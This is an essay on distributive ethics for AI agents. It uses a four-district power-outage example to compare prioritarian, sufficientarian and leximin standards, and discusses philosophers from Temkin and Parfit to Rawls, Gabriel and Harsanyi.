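The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are. He thinks the levelling-down objection relies on a principle we should reject, that one outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for somebody. The principle seems to fail when a woman can either have a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child, whose life will be happy. Having the first child isn't worse for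 that child, who would otherwise never exist, yet it still seems the worse outcome.

The counterexample is a good one, but prioritarians can reject the principle and still find nothing good about four people falling from 3, 7, 10 and 15 to 1, 1, 5 and 5. The gaps between them narrow, but the worst-off person loses two-thirds of what they had.

The dispute matters less for the design of AI agents than this suggests. The Decomposition Theorem implies that every prioritarian ranking is also a ranking by total welfare minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian agent that used the matching measure would always make the same choices as a prioritarian one, so no auditor could tell the two apart by what they chose.

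Some egalitarian rules do lead to different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one that multiplies the lowest of three welfare levels by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, and adds the results. Able and Baker can have either 50 and 100 or 54 and 90, and the choice doesn't affect a third person, Rick. If Rick is at 70, the rule favours 54 and 90 by 392 to 390. If he is at 10, it favours 50 and 100 by 230 to 228. Prioritarians think the welfare of unaffected people should not change the choice, a condition they call separability. Temkin thinks it can matter how other people fare, because fairness is a comparison between people.

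Separability is very useful to agents that decide separately. An agent that schedules repairs in D still has to track D's level, but it can ignore every district its decision doesn't affect. Under the egalitarian rule, it would need figures for the whole grid.

### Who chooses the parameter, and how

Parfit concedes that his view does not specify how much priority the worse off should get, and that we must use our judgement. Adler and Norheim (2022), in their introduction to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, treat this freedom as a strength. Utilitarians give the worse off no priority and leximin gives them absolute priority, while a prioritarian can choose any degree in between that seems reasonable. That is a fair answer for someone thinking through their own moral views, but it is less reassuring for an agent, because anyone who knows the four plans can pick the degree of priority that yields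 the plan they want.

Adler's method for forming the judgement is to consider leaky transfers, in which the recipient gains less than the giver loses. If one person has twice the welfare of another, how many units would it be right to take from the better-off person to give the other one unit? For small transfers, the answer is at most 1.4 units if γ is 0.5, 2 units if γ is 1, and 4 units if γ is 2. Someone who is sure that 4 is too many has ruled out a γ of 2, the value that leads to Plan 4.

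By the same method, with Parfit's numbers for Nagel's case, moving to the city is better only if γ is above about 1.88. A parent who moves to the suburb may still be a prioritarian, for example one who uses logarithmic weights. Parfit warns that the figures are rough, so they can't fix a value for γ, but they show that choosing the city, which many people find natural, requires giving quite strong priority to the worse off.

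Surveys offer a less personal method. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 adults in the UK how important it is to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, from different starting points. With the importance of a rise from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer was 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 60 from 7 to 8, and 49 from 9 to 10. These answers fit a parameter of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's life satisfaction scores.

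Weights of this size can change which policy ranks higher. Layard and Oparina compare a programme that raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with an equally expensive one that raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more life satisfaction in total, but with the public's weights the first has the higher weighted total, 100,000 to 75,000.

The estimate is less firm than its small margin of error suggests. About a fifth of the respondents said the questions made no sense to them, and this group showed no extra concern for the worse off. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, the parameter was 0.61. In the outage, the estimate for the whole sample would lead to Plan 1, but a value of 0.61 would lead to Plan 2.

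Other methods give much higher figures. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a survey by Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 people in the UK to choose between gambles over life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 counts for 100, a rise from 8 to 10 counts for more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's data and between about 2 and 13 in Cooper's, depending on how the answers are combined. A parameter of 2 would give 10. People's choices between gambles probably reflect their caution about risk as well as their concern for others, so the higher figures probably don't measure priority alone.

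Health economists use even higher parameters. *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* assesses an English screening programme that improves health overall but widens health inequality. The programme is worthwhile with a parameter of 3.5, the most recent estimate for England, and would stop being worthwhile only above 10. Reporting this threshold is good practice because readers who disagree about the parameter can see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion. It mostly doesn't for the screening programme, but the choice of plan in the outage example depends on it.

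Nobody should copy a parameter from one field to another, however. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* cites research that puts the English public's parameter for health closer to 10. At that value, health gains for the most deprived group count for 4.79 times as much as gains for the best-off group on one measure of health, and 21.69 times as much on another. A gap of only 17% between the groups would produce the weight of 4.79. The gap between A and D is far wider, and with the same parameter one unit for D would outweigh more than a billion units for A.

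The right inequality-aversion parameter may vary with overall welfare. With a fixed parameter, an Atkinson function ranks plans the same way when every welfare level is halved, so a disaster that hits everyone in proportion doesn't change which plan is best. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies rules under which it can. Under one type, decisions become more utilitarian as overall welfare falls, much as intensive care units change their criteria in a crisis. Under the opposite type, the worst off get more weight as conditions deteriorate. Both types have some appeal in a power shortage.

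### The need for a meaningful zero

Atkinson weights depend on the ratio between welfare levels, so they depend on where the scale's zero is set. When γ is 1 or more, a district at zero has a score of minus infinity, and the agents would accept almost any loss elsewhere to keep it just above zero. For negative welfare, the formula is undefined at some values of γ, because it requires the square root or logarithm of a negative number, and it gives perverse results at some others. Nebel points out that with γ = 3, the score rises when somebody with negative welfare becomes even worse off.

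Whether this matters depends on what zero means. Many philosophers set it at a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, and a life of unrelieved suffering would then be below it. Adler acknowledges the problem as a "significant downside" of the Atkinson family. Nebel considers several ways around it, some of which Adler has suggested:

- Use the formula only when everyone's life is worth living. Nebel objects that we can never be certain of this for a whole society, and even a small chance of negative welfare spoils the calculation.
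- Move the zero down, so that even bad lives have positive numbers. Adler's work on climate policy with the economist Nicolas Treich sets a neutral life above zero. Nebel replies that no life is so bad that a worse one is impossible, so there is no natural place to stop.
- Set the zero afresh for each decision, at the lowest level that anyone reaches under any option.

The last suggestion lets a plan that nobody would adopt change the agents' choice in the outage example. The lowest level in the four plans is 6, so the agents subtract 6 from every figure. With γ = 0.5, they now choose Plan 2 instead of Plan 1. If somebody then proposes a fifth plan that is worse for every district and leaves D at 0, the zero point moves back to its original place. The agents return to Plan 1, and D loses four units. Nebel warns that people could manipulate decisions by adding options of this kind, and an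 agent that accepts proposals from other agents would be easy to manipulate in this way.

Adler keeps the Atkinson family because it is the only prioritarian one whose rankings stay the same when we multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number. That seems a reasonable demand, since the choice of unit is arbitrary. But no prioritarian rule can meet it and also handle negative welfare. Suppose that, starting with everyone at zero, a gain of 1 for one person offsets a loss of L for another. If the unit doesn't matter, a gain of 2 offsets a loss of 2L. By the Pigou–Dalton condition, it would be better to split that gain equally between two people and that loss equally between two others. Yet the result is the original trade made twice, which should be only as good as when everyone was at zero.

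Nebel would give up the demand rather than the priority view, and argues that the formula should apply to amounts of welfare with a unit attached instead of bare numbers. This allows other functions, and Lumer, in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, favours exponential ones such as g(w) = −e^(−aw), where a sets the degree of priority. These work for negative welfare, and adding a constant to every level doesn't change the ranking, so they need no meaningful zero. But the value of a depends on the unit, so if we double all the numbers on the scale, we have to halve a to keep the same ranking. A standard that used such a function would have to specify both the welfare scale and a.

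## The sufficientarian case: keep as many as possible above a threshold

Prioritarians give the worse off extra weight at every level, even when everybody is doing well. Sufficientarians think this concern should stop, or at least change, once people have enough. The modern debate began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that morality requires each person to have enough, and that inequality among people who all have enough does not matter morally. Frankfurt was mainly attacking economic equality, and *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* notes that he never developed the idea into a definite ethics of distribution.

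### Equal shares that save nobody

In Frankfurt's example, ten people have forty units of a resource between them, and each needs five units to survive. If they share equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but if eight people get five units each, those eight survive.

Power shortages can have the same structure. Suppose ten clinics store vaccines that spoil unless the fridge runs for five hours a day, and the grid can supply only forty fridge-hours a day. Splitting the hours equally gives each clinic four and ruins all ten stocks, while giving five hours to each of eight clinics saves their stocks.

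The sufficientarian view is strongest when losses are unavoidable. When everyone can have enough, Frankfurt's indifference to how the surplus is divided is hard to accept. But in a shortage, spreading losses evenly may leave everyone with too little to be of any use. Sufficientarians would instead place the losses on people who can bear them and still have enough. If that isn't possible, they would leave as few people short as they can.

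But the example doesn't favour sufficientarians over their rivals. Utilitarians and prioritarians would also save the eight. So would anyone who follows leximin, because the two worst-off people die either way and the third worst-off lives only if the shares are unequal. Frankfurt's case is an argument against dividing resources equally, and none of the four standards requires equal division.

An agent that measures shortfalls in resources would also go wrong in this case. The total shortfall is ten units whether equal shares leave ten people one unit short each or saving eight people leaves the other two five units short each. The agent would therefore be indifferent between two deaths and ten, and if it gave any extra weight to large shortfalls, it would let everyone die. Measuring welfare instead avoids the problem, because four units do no more good than none to someone who dies anyway.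 Hun Chung has objected more generally that sufficientarians give implausible answers in "lifeboat cases", where we can save some of a group but not all. Davies replies in *The prospects for 'prospect utilitarianism'* (2022) that the objection is misplaced.

### What changes once people have enough

Paula Casal separated two claims in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). The positive thesis is that it matters for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is the "rejection of egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning at least above some critical threshold" (Casal, quoted in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*). Many people who care about equality or priority can accept the positive thesis, but the negative thesis is much more controversial.

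Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* argues for a threshold by challenging the priority view. Ten people are at welfare level 1 and 15,000 are at 98. We can raise each of the ten by 50 units, or give each of the 15,000 a chocolate that raises them by one. Crisp's illustrative weights for each one-unit gain fall steadily, from 100 for a rise from 1 to 2, to 1 for a rise from 100 to 101. Helping the ten scores 37,750, and giving out the chocolates scores 45,000. Whatever the weights, the chocolates score higher if enough well-off people receive them.

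One repair is to give additional people less weight the better off they are. Crisp objects with his Beverly Hills case. We can offer fine wine to either ten people at level 80 or 10,000 people at level 90, and the wine would raise each recipient by two units. If the discount for numbers is strong enough, we should give the wine to the ten, which he finds absurd. He concludes that people at such levels have no claim to priority just because others are better off.

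Crisp's alternative uses an imaginary impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, but not for people who have enough. Under the resulting Compassion Principle, any non-trivial benefit to someone below the threshold takes absolute priority over benefits above it. Below the threshold, benefits count for more the worse off the recipient is. No one above it has priority over anyone else above it, and Crisp suggests maximising total welfare as one plausible rule for that group.

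A prioritarian can reject his reading of the wine case. With logarithmic weights, a gain of two units counts only about 12% more at level 80 than at level 90, and a reason that small is easy to mistake for no reason at all. Temkin (2003) also contests the case in *Egalitarianism Defended*, because it is an objection to egalitarianism too.

Absolute priority for people below the threshold can impose very large losses on people above it. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 24 and any number of others are at 100. The agents must take either two units from the first person or 74 from each of the others. Crisp's principle requires them to take the 74. He accepts the equivalent result for benefits because he thinks there is something special about helping a person who still warrants compassion.

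In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) makes the weaker claim that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that once they have it, our reasons for benefiting them further change. Shields (2017) later explicitly rejects the negative thesis, arguing that distribution still matters above the threshold, but for different reasons.

### Headcount and shortfall

Sufficientarians also need a way to compare options that leave somebody short. Let θ (theta) be the threshold. For an option x, the two usual measures are

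H(x) = the number of parties with wᵢ(x) < θ

S(x) = the sum of θ − wᵢ(x) over those parties.

H is the headcount and S is the total shortfall. With a threshold of 25, the four outage plans compare as follows.

| | Districts below 25 | C's shortfall | D's shortfall | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Plan 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Plan 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Plan 4 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 |

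Agents that minimise the headcount choose Plan 3, and agents that minimise the shortfall choose Plan 2. A rule that only requires a floor of 25 for everyone doesn't select any plan, because none achieves it. Floor constraints are popular in experiments and easy to write into a standard as a hard limit, but they need a second instruction for cases in which the floor is out of reach.

If the threshold is 23 instead of 25, C has enough at 24. Plans 1, 2 and 3 then tie on headcount, with one district short in each, so the agents need another way to choose between them. The next table covers a wider range of thresholds.

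| Threshold | Smallest headcount | Smallest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Plan 4 | Plan 4 |
| 18 | All four tie | Plan 4 |
| 23 | Plans 1, 2 and 3 tie | Plan 2 |
| 25 | Plan 3 | Plan 2 |
| 30 | All four tie | Plan 2 |
| 55 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| 65 | All four tie | Plan 1 |

Plan 3 is best by headcount only if the threshold is above 24 and no higher than 26. Few welfare indices are accurate enough to place a district within a band that narrow. Plan 2 has the smallest shortfall for every threshold between 22 and 58, so agents that use the shortfall can be quite wrong about the threshold and still make the same choice.

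### Letting the worst-off sink further

Choosing Plan 3 over Plan 2 raises C from 24 to 26 but lowers D from 10 to 6. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, calls the complaint about such choices the absolutism objection. He quotes Shlomi Segall's version, in which better-off Smith gets help because it would lift him over the threshold, while worse-off Jones gets none because it would still leave him just short. A headcount agent would even let D fall to zero to keep C at 25, since D is below the threshold anyway.

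The philosopher Dale Dorsey accepts this. He holds that an outcome in which more people reach the basic minimum is better, whatever happens above and below it. That is reasonable when missing the threshold means death, because the size of a person's ration makes no difference if they die anyway. But in that case everyone who misses the threshold ends at the same welfare level, which an agent that measures welfare properly already takes into account. D's residents are alive at both 6 and 10, and better off at 10.

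*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) argues that headcount has two further defects. It conflicts with the Pareto principle, because if A fell from 90 to 30 under Plan 3 and nobody gained, the headcount would still be one. It also conflicts with the Pigou–Dalton condition, which rules out Plan 3.

Their own proposal, which partly formalises Crisp's, works in two steps. The agents first score each option by the parties it leaves below the threshold. Each of these parties adds g(w) − δ to the score, where g is an increasing, strictly concave function, as in the prioritarian formula, and δ is at least as large as any value of g below the threshold. Each therefore lowers the score, and worse-off parties lower it more. The agents choose the option with the highest score and break ties with a second sum, over the parties at or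 above the threshold.

A larger δ adds a fixed penalty for each party that lacks enough. Suppose the penalty is p and shortfalls carry no extra weight for the worse off. Plan 2 then has a total badness of 16 + 2p and Plan 3 has 19 + p, so the agents choose Plan 2 when p is below 3 and Plan 3 when it is above 3. A very large penalty makes them minimise the headcount. Whether to minimise headcount or total shortfall therefore depends on how much crossing the threshold itself matters.

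With logarithmic weights and no penalty, Plans 2 and 4 tie in the first step, because 24 × 10 equals 20 × 12. The agents then compare the plans for A and B, who are both better off under Plan 2. Stronger priority below the threshold would lead the agents to Plan 4.

The proposal also includes a critical level, the lifetime welfare at which adding one more person makes a population neither better nor worse. Bossert and colleagues prove that, if people below the threshold have absolute priority, a constant critical level can't be lower than the threshold without violating the Pareto principle. This matters for policies that affect how many people will ever exist, but hardly at all for a power cut.

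Their version avoids the problems with headcount, but it still gives absolute priority to people below the threshold. With a threshold of 18, the agents would choose Plan 4 over Plan 2, sparing D two units by taking 35 more from A, B and C. Exact ties are also rare in real data, so as long as anyone is below the threshold, losses above it will almost never affect the decision. If some people will stay below it whatever anyone does, the agents must keep taking from everyone else for as long as this helps those people even slightly.

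### Losses among people who have enough

Casal describes a hospital that already meets all its patients' needs and then receives a lavish donation. If the administrators arbitrarily spend it all on luxuries for a few patients, that seems unfair, although every patient has enough. *Utility, Priorities, and Quiescent Sufficiency* quotes her similar point about losses, that sufficientarians "cannot support the preference for progressive over regressive taxes", even when the taxes fall only on the super-rich and people who barely have enough for a decent life.

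Suppose either district A or district B has to lose 20 units, so they end at either 80 and 60 or 100 and 40. Both districts stay well above 25 either way, so the negative thesis gives the agents no reason to prefer either outcome. Crisp's suggestion of maximising the total doesn't help, because the totals are equal. Most people would surely take the 20 units from A.

Ignoring losses above the threshold is especially risky when agents decide separately. C starts at 30, and the threshold is 25. Four agents each take 1.5 units from C, and each calculates that this leaves C at 28.5, well above the threshold. Together they bring C down to 24. If losses above the threshold don't count, none of the agents had a reason to hold back.

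Some sufficientarians defend indifference to inequality above the threshold by setting the threshold high. Timmer reports that David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen find this indifference plausible once people are free from duress. A high threshold makes inequality above it less troubling, but it also gives absolute priority to many people who are only moderately badly off.

Others give up the indifference to how losses are distributed above the threshold. Bossert and colleagues allow a concave function there as well, which would lead an agent following their view to take the 20 units from A. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, welcomes Shields's view because it doesn't deny that inequalities above the threshold can be unjust.

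A simple standard in the spirit of Shields's view would count one unit of welfare below 25 as much as k units above it. In the outage example, the agents choose Plan 1 if k is below 3.5 and Plan 2 if it is above. This avoids both absolute priority and indifference, but somebody has to choose k. Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, says that Shields tells us too little about how to weigh different kinds of reasons, and doubts that we need the shift at all. The doubt is fair, since an agent with these weights behaves like a prioritarian whose weights drop all at once at 25.

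### Where to put the line

Frankfurt's example sets the threshold at survival. If survival required 11 units in the outage, both measures would lead to Plan 4, the only plan that keeps D alive. In his general account, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. Contentment alone would be a poor guide for an AI agent, because people who have been poor for a long time may have learned to expect little.

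Basic needs are a more common choice of threshold. Crisp thinks that threshold is too low. In a society of very wealthy people and a poor group whose needs are all met, he thinks compassion still favours some transfers to the poor, even if they spend the money on things they don't need. He tentatively suggests a much higher threshold, on which eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being.

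Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, define "enough" as freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central aspects of human life. This definition suits power cuts fairly well because it focuses on whether people can stay warm, work and look after their children. Shields has proposed a threshold of sufficient autonomy, but Huseby objects that Shields hasn't specified where it lies.

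The period over which welfare is measured also matters. Bossert and colleagues apply their threshold to welfare over a whole life, which an outage of a few hours barely changes for most people. Crisp describes a rich person whose life as a whole is at level 100 but who is now dying painfully at level 5. He would relieve her pain before helping a poorer person who is steadily at 30. He concludes that we have to consider both the whole life and the present moment, which seems right for an agent deciding whose heating to cut.

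Critics doubt that any threshold can matter as much as sufficientarians claim, since a district at 24.9 is very like one at 25. Richard Arneson argues that a small change in the facts should not make a large difference to what we ought to do. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, connect a similar requirement, which they call continuity, with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike.

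Timmer has several replies. Day and night are different even though there is no exact moment when one becomes the other. Some aims can also be fully met. Someone free from deprivation, for example, doesn't become freer from it by getting richer. And a society may need a threshold to say what its members owe each other, even if nothing in nature fixes the number. It can choose the number by a fair democratic procedure and let people challenge it.

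These replies justify having a threshold, but they don't make its exact position a good reason to take four units from D. Timmer also suggests treating people as below the threshold when it is unclear whether they have enough. If the agents apply that caution to any district within two units of 25, C counts as short even with 26 units. Plan 3 then leaves two districts short, like every other plan, and loses its only advantage. Agents that minimise the shortfall would still choose Plan 2, whether the line is at 25 or 27.

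## The leximin case: protect the worst-off first

Leximin needs neither a threshold nor a priority parameter, so nobody has to decide how many units for A are worth one unit for D. The agents choose Plan 4 because D does best under it. A's residents may well object to losing 30 units, but they still end up far better off than D's.

The case for leximin starts with the worst-off, who seem to have the strongest complaint about any distribution. An agent that follows leximin can always answer them that any other option would have left someone at least as badly off.

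### Why the tie-breaking matters

To apply leximin, the agents list the final welfare levels under each plan from lowest to highest. They compare two plans at the first position where the lists differ, and the plan with the higher level there is better. Maximin compares only the lowest level in each list.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 100 |
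| Plan 2 | 10 | 24 | 54 | 92 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 26 | 52 | 90 |
| Plan 4 | 12 | 20 | 45 | 70 |

Leximin ranks Plan 4 first, then Plans 2, 3 and 1. Maximin gives the same ranking, except that Plans 3 and 1 tie.

Maximin ignores everything above the lowest level, which can be disastrous. Take the fault in the levelling-down example, which brought A, B and C down to 12 after Plan 4. The lowest level is 12 with or without the fault, so agents that follow maximin have no reason to prevent it. Agents that follow leximin would prevent it, because the second-lowest level would fall from 20 to 12. Unlike maximin, leximin satisfies the Pareto principle, so it rules out pointless losses even to people who are not the worst-off.

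However, the tie-breaking can lead to large losses for a small gain. Leximin ranks Plan 3 above Plan 1 because C gets two more units, even though A and B lose 18 between them.

Choosing Plan 4 over Plan 1 increases the total loss even more, adding 43 units to spare D six. Leximin sets no limit on how much loss the agents would accept to protect the worst-off district. If Plan 4 were unavailable, leximin would favour a plan that left all four districts at 11 over Plan 2, even though D would gain only one unit and the others would lose 137.

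### From two-party conflicts to leximin

Few people would accept that last trade without an argument for it. The best-known one starts from a condition that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Suppose two options differ for only two parties, one of whom is worse off than the other under both. Hammond's equity condition favours the option that is better for the worse-off party.

Unlike the Pigou–Dalton condition, it applies even when the better-off party loses far more than the other gains.

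From this condition and three others, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derive leximin, using an argument they credit to Hammond. The other conditions are the Pareto principle, anonymity, and a requirement that the ranking of two options depends only on welfare in those two options. The outage example shows how the argument works. Start with Plan 2, which leaves A at 92, B at 54, C at 24 and D at 10, and make four changes:

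1. Lower A from 92 to 70 and raise D from 10 to 10.5. Only A and D are affected and D is worse off throughout, so by Hammond's condition this is an improvement.
2. Lower B from 54 to 45 and raise D to 11. This is an improvement for the same reason.
3. Lower C from 24 to 20 and raise D to 11.5. This is another improvement.
4. Raise D to 12 and leave the others alone. This is an improvement by the Pareto principle.

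The result is Plan 4, so Plan 4 is better than Plan 2. The same method works for any number of parties, because D's gain can always be divided into enough small gains to pair one with each loss. Anyone who sides with the worse-off party in every two-party conflict must therefore side with the worst-off party against everyone else combined. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe this as a kind of dictatorship in which the dictator is whoever holds a certain rank, not a named person.

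Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves a more general result. Under certain conditions, if choices depend on comparisons of welfare levels and are equitable in some sense whenever only two people have a stake, they are equitable in the same sense for any number of people. Tungodden (1999), in *Hammond Equity*, shows that a much weaker condition on two-person conflicts is still enough to yield leximin.

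The logic is sound, so critics have to reject the starting point. In the first step, A loses 44 times as much as D gains. A prioritarian with logarithmic weights would reject that step, and most people who saw the figures probably would too. Hammond's condition is attractive when we imagine the rich party losing a modest amount, but it applies to losses of any size.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin a second way, without assuming Hammond's condition. Suppose the agents can tell which of two districts is worse off but can't compare the sizes of gains and losses. Then only the order of their figures matters, and they could use any other figures in the same order. For example, replacing every level w with −1/w keeps the order. Between Plans 2 and 4, A loses 22 units and D gains two on the original scale, but on the new one D's gain is nearly five times A's loss.

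In a conflict between A and D, the agents therefore can't consider who has more at stake. If they also ignore unaffected parties, they must side either always with the worse-off party or always with the better-off one. The second policy leads to "leximax", which gives absolute priority to the best-off position. Once we rule that out, only leximin is left.

Utilitarianism satisfies all the same conditions except the one about information. If agents can compare gains and losses but not levels, the conditions lead to utilitarianism's simple sum. The choice between the two standards would depend on what the agents can measure, which seems an odd way to settle a moral question. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that needing less information is a real advantage for leximin once we allow any comparisons between people. Agents with the outage table can compare both levels and differences, so this theorem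 doesn't require them to use either standard.

### Leximin as the limit of the priority view

The Atkinson rankings approach leximin as γ grows because the worst-off party's penalty increasingly outweighs the others. When γ is above 1, ranking plans by their Atkinson scores is equivalent to giving each party a penalty of 1 ÷ w^(γ−1) and choosing the plan with the smallest total penalty. Under Plan 2, D is at 10 and C is at 24, so D's penalty is 2.4 times C's when γ is 2, about 33 times when γ is 5, and about 2,640 times when γ is 10.

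With a large enough γ, the penalty for the lowest level outweighs all the others combined, so the plan with the higher minimum ranks higher. If two plans have the same minimum, those penalties cancel out and the next-lowest level determines the ranking. In the outage example, γ only has to exceed about 2.15 for the Atkinson ranking of the four plans to match the leximin ranking.

But no finite γ matches leximin in every case. When γ is 5, raising D from 10 to 10.1 is worth taking four units from one district at 24, but not from each of two such districts. Under leximin, it would be worth taking four units from each of a thousand.

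When welfare varies continuously, no single score can represent leximin, so an agent that maximises one number can only approximate it with a large γ. To apply leximin exactly, the agent has to compare the ordered lists directly.

Bosmans shows that whether leximin is the most extreme form of inequality aversion, as people often call it, depends on the definition. By one criterion, based on the shares of the total that different groups hold, extreme inequality aversion conflicts with the principle that a gain for anyone is an improvement. Leximin satisfies that principle, so it ranks D at 12 and A at 1,000 above both at 11.

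### What Rawls's difference principle covers

Many people associate leximin with John Rawls, whose difference principle says that social and economic inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls argued for this principle by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974), he distinguishes maximin as a standard of equity from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things".

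The difference principle is narrower than leximin in several ways. It concerns primary goods, such as income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, which people need whatever their aims in life. The least advantaged are those with the poorest prospects for these goods over a complete life. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take precedence over the principle.

It also applies to the basic structure of society, meaning how the main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the economy, fit together and divide the benefits of cooperation. Rawls did not expect parents to follow the principle when dividing things among their children. He distinguished the justice of institutions from the problem of allocating a given stock of goods among people whose needs we know and who did not cooperate to produce it. An agent choosing among four outage plans has a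 problem much closer to this kind of allocation.

This restriction makes sense because people can plan their lives around public rules, such as taxes, that they know in advance. If officials adjusted every transaction to favour whoever was worst off at that moment, people could not plan this way. A few hours without power also barely changes most people's lifetime prospects, so ranking the four plans by primary goods might give very different results from the table.

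### Whether AI agents belong to the basic structure

An AI system could still fall under the difference principle if it became part of the basic structure. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that some systems are already part of it, such as software that helps decide who gets bail, welfare payments, public housing, loans and insurance. In his view, society's main institutions are now combinations of people and technology, and AI affects how they distribute benefits and burdens.

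Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, takes from Rawls two reasons for applying principles of justice to a practice. The first is that the practice is needed to maintain "background justice". Many separate choices, each acceptable alone, can add up to inequalities that leave some people unable to refuse the terms the powerful offer, so institutions have to correct for the cumulative effect. The second is that the practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's chances in life. Gabriel thinks both reasons apply to the systems he lists.

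He concludes that such a system must make the worst-off as well off as they could be under any alternative design, and that improving on the status quo is not enough. Nor is it enough to correct the results later through taxes and benefits, partly because some harms, such as damage to self-respect, are hard to repair with money. He adds that the people affected must be able to know and accept the system's principles.

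A controller that decides, in every shortage, which districts lose power might well qualify, at least if shortages are frequent and serious. But Gabriel's argument is about how to design a system, and a design that is best for the worst-off doesn't have to follow leximin in every decision.

Suppose storms hit two districts equally often, one at a time. Without intervention, the damaged district falls to 10 and the other stays at 30. The agents can raise the damaged district to 11 by lowering the other to 21. Leximin requires this every time, and over many storms each district averages 16. If the agents never intervene, each averages 20. Both districts therefore do better in the long run if the agents don't apply leximin to each storm separately. The two approaches differ less when the same district is always the worst off, as D may be.

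So Gabriel's argument applies to an individual decision only through the rule behind it. This still matters for AI agents, because a developer can put the same rule into thousands of agents at once, and their habits then affect people much as an institution's rules do. The idea of background justice also fits AI collectives well, since four agents that each take a tolerable 1.5 units from D create the kind of cumulative harm that worried Rawls. His remedy was to regulate the background conditions so that individuals didn't have to track the whole distribution in every transaction. This suggests giving AI agents a shared rule about the cumulative burden on D, set and monitored at the level of the grid.

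Gabriel is more cautious about extending the principles to AI outside the main social and economic institutions, an attempt he calls "somewhat inconclusive". He thinks many such systems have profound effects, but he finds it less clear that they are needed for background justice. He still holds that these systems must be compatible with just institutions. An agent that runs one household's appliances would have to meet that weaker requirement, which doesn't include maximising the position of the worst-off.

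### Harsanyi's medical cases

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacks the difference principle with cases in which helping the worst-off does very little good. In one, two patients have pneumonia and will die without an antibiotic, but there is only enough for one of them. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to B, who is less fortunate, while utilitarianism and common sense give it to A.

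This case is less decisive than it looks, because Harsanyi's verdict depends on measuring welfare over a whole life. Suppose both patients are 40, and the drug would give A another 40 years or B another six months. If the doctor measures only the good life each patient has still to come, one of them gets nothing whichever patient is treated, so leximin breaks the tie in favour of the larger benefit and A gets the drug. If the doctor measures welfare over a whole life, and illness has already made B's life worse than A's, B is worse off with or without the drug, so leximin gives it to B.

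Another of his cases is harder for defenders of leximin to answer. A very expensive treatment would slightly improve the life of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. If that person would be the worst-off with or without the treatment, leximin requires it, no matter how many students lose their places or how much they wanted them. A prioritarian can object that the benefit is too small, but a defender of leximin can't.

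Rawls believed that giving priority to the worst-off followed from Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to does not use them as a means. If it did, he adds, refusing A a life-saving drug to give B a small benefit would be a worse violation than refusing B that benefit. He seems right, because Kant's principle rules out some ways of treating people but doesn't determine whose claim to a scarce drug is stronger.

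In his 1974 paper, Rawls answered that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for small-scale situations such as a doctor's treatment of patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He said the same conflict arises when a country decides whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people would have to be involved before the basic principles of morality changed.

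Harsanyi's large-scale version is a fair challenge, because a national health policy is much more like an institution than one doctor's choice is. But Rawls doesn't need to name a number of people at which his principle starts to apply. He can distinguish between setting a society's rules and allocating a particular resource within them, and small groups can have rules too. Rawls also argued that a society that met his other requirements would rarely face a choice in which a tiny gain for the worst-off meant a huge loss for everyone else, because it would have many possible arrangements and could transfer some of the gains.

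That defence supports the difference principle but weakens the case for leximin in AI agents. An agent in an emergency can't redesign the economy or arrange transfers, and its few options may include the sort of trade that Rawls thought unlikely.

### When one wrong figure decides everything

Harsanyi criticizes maximin but thinks it can be a useful approximation, for instance in the theory of taxation, because it doesn't need detailed comparisons of how much people gain or lose. In the outage example, the agents could overstate all of A's levels by 50 units and still correctly choose Plan 4 under leximin, because A would still be above D.

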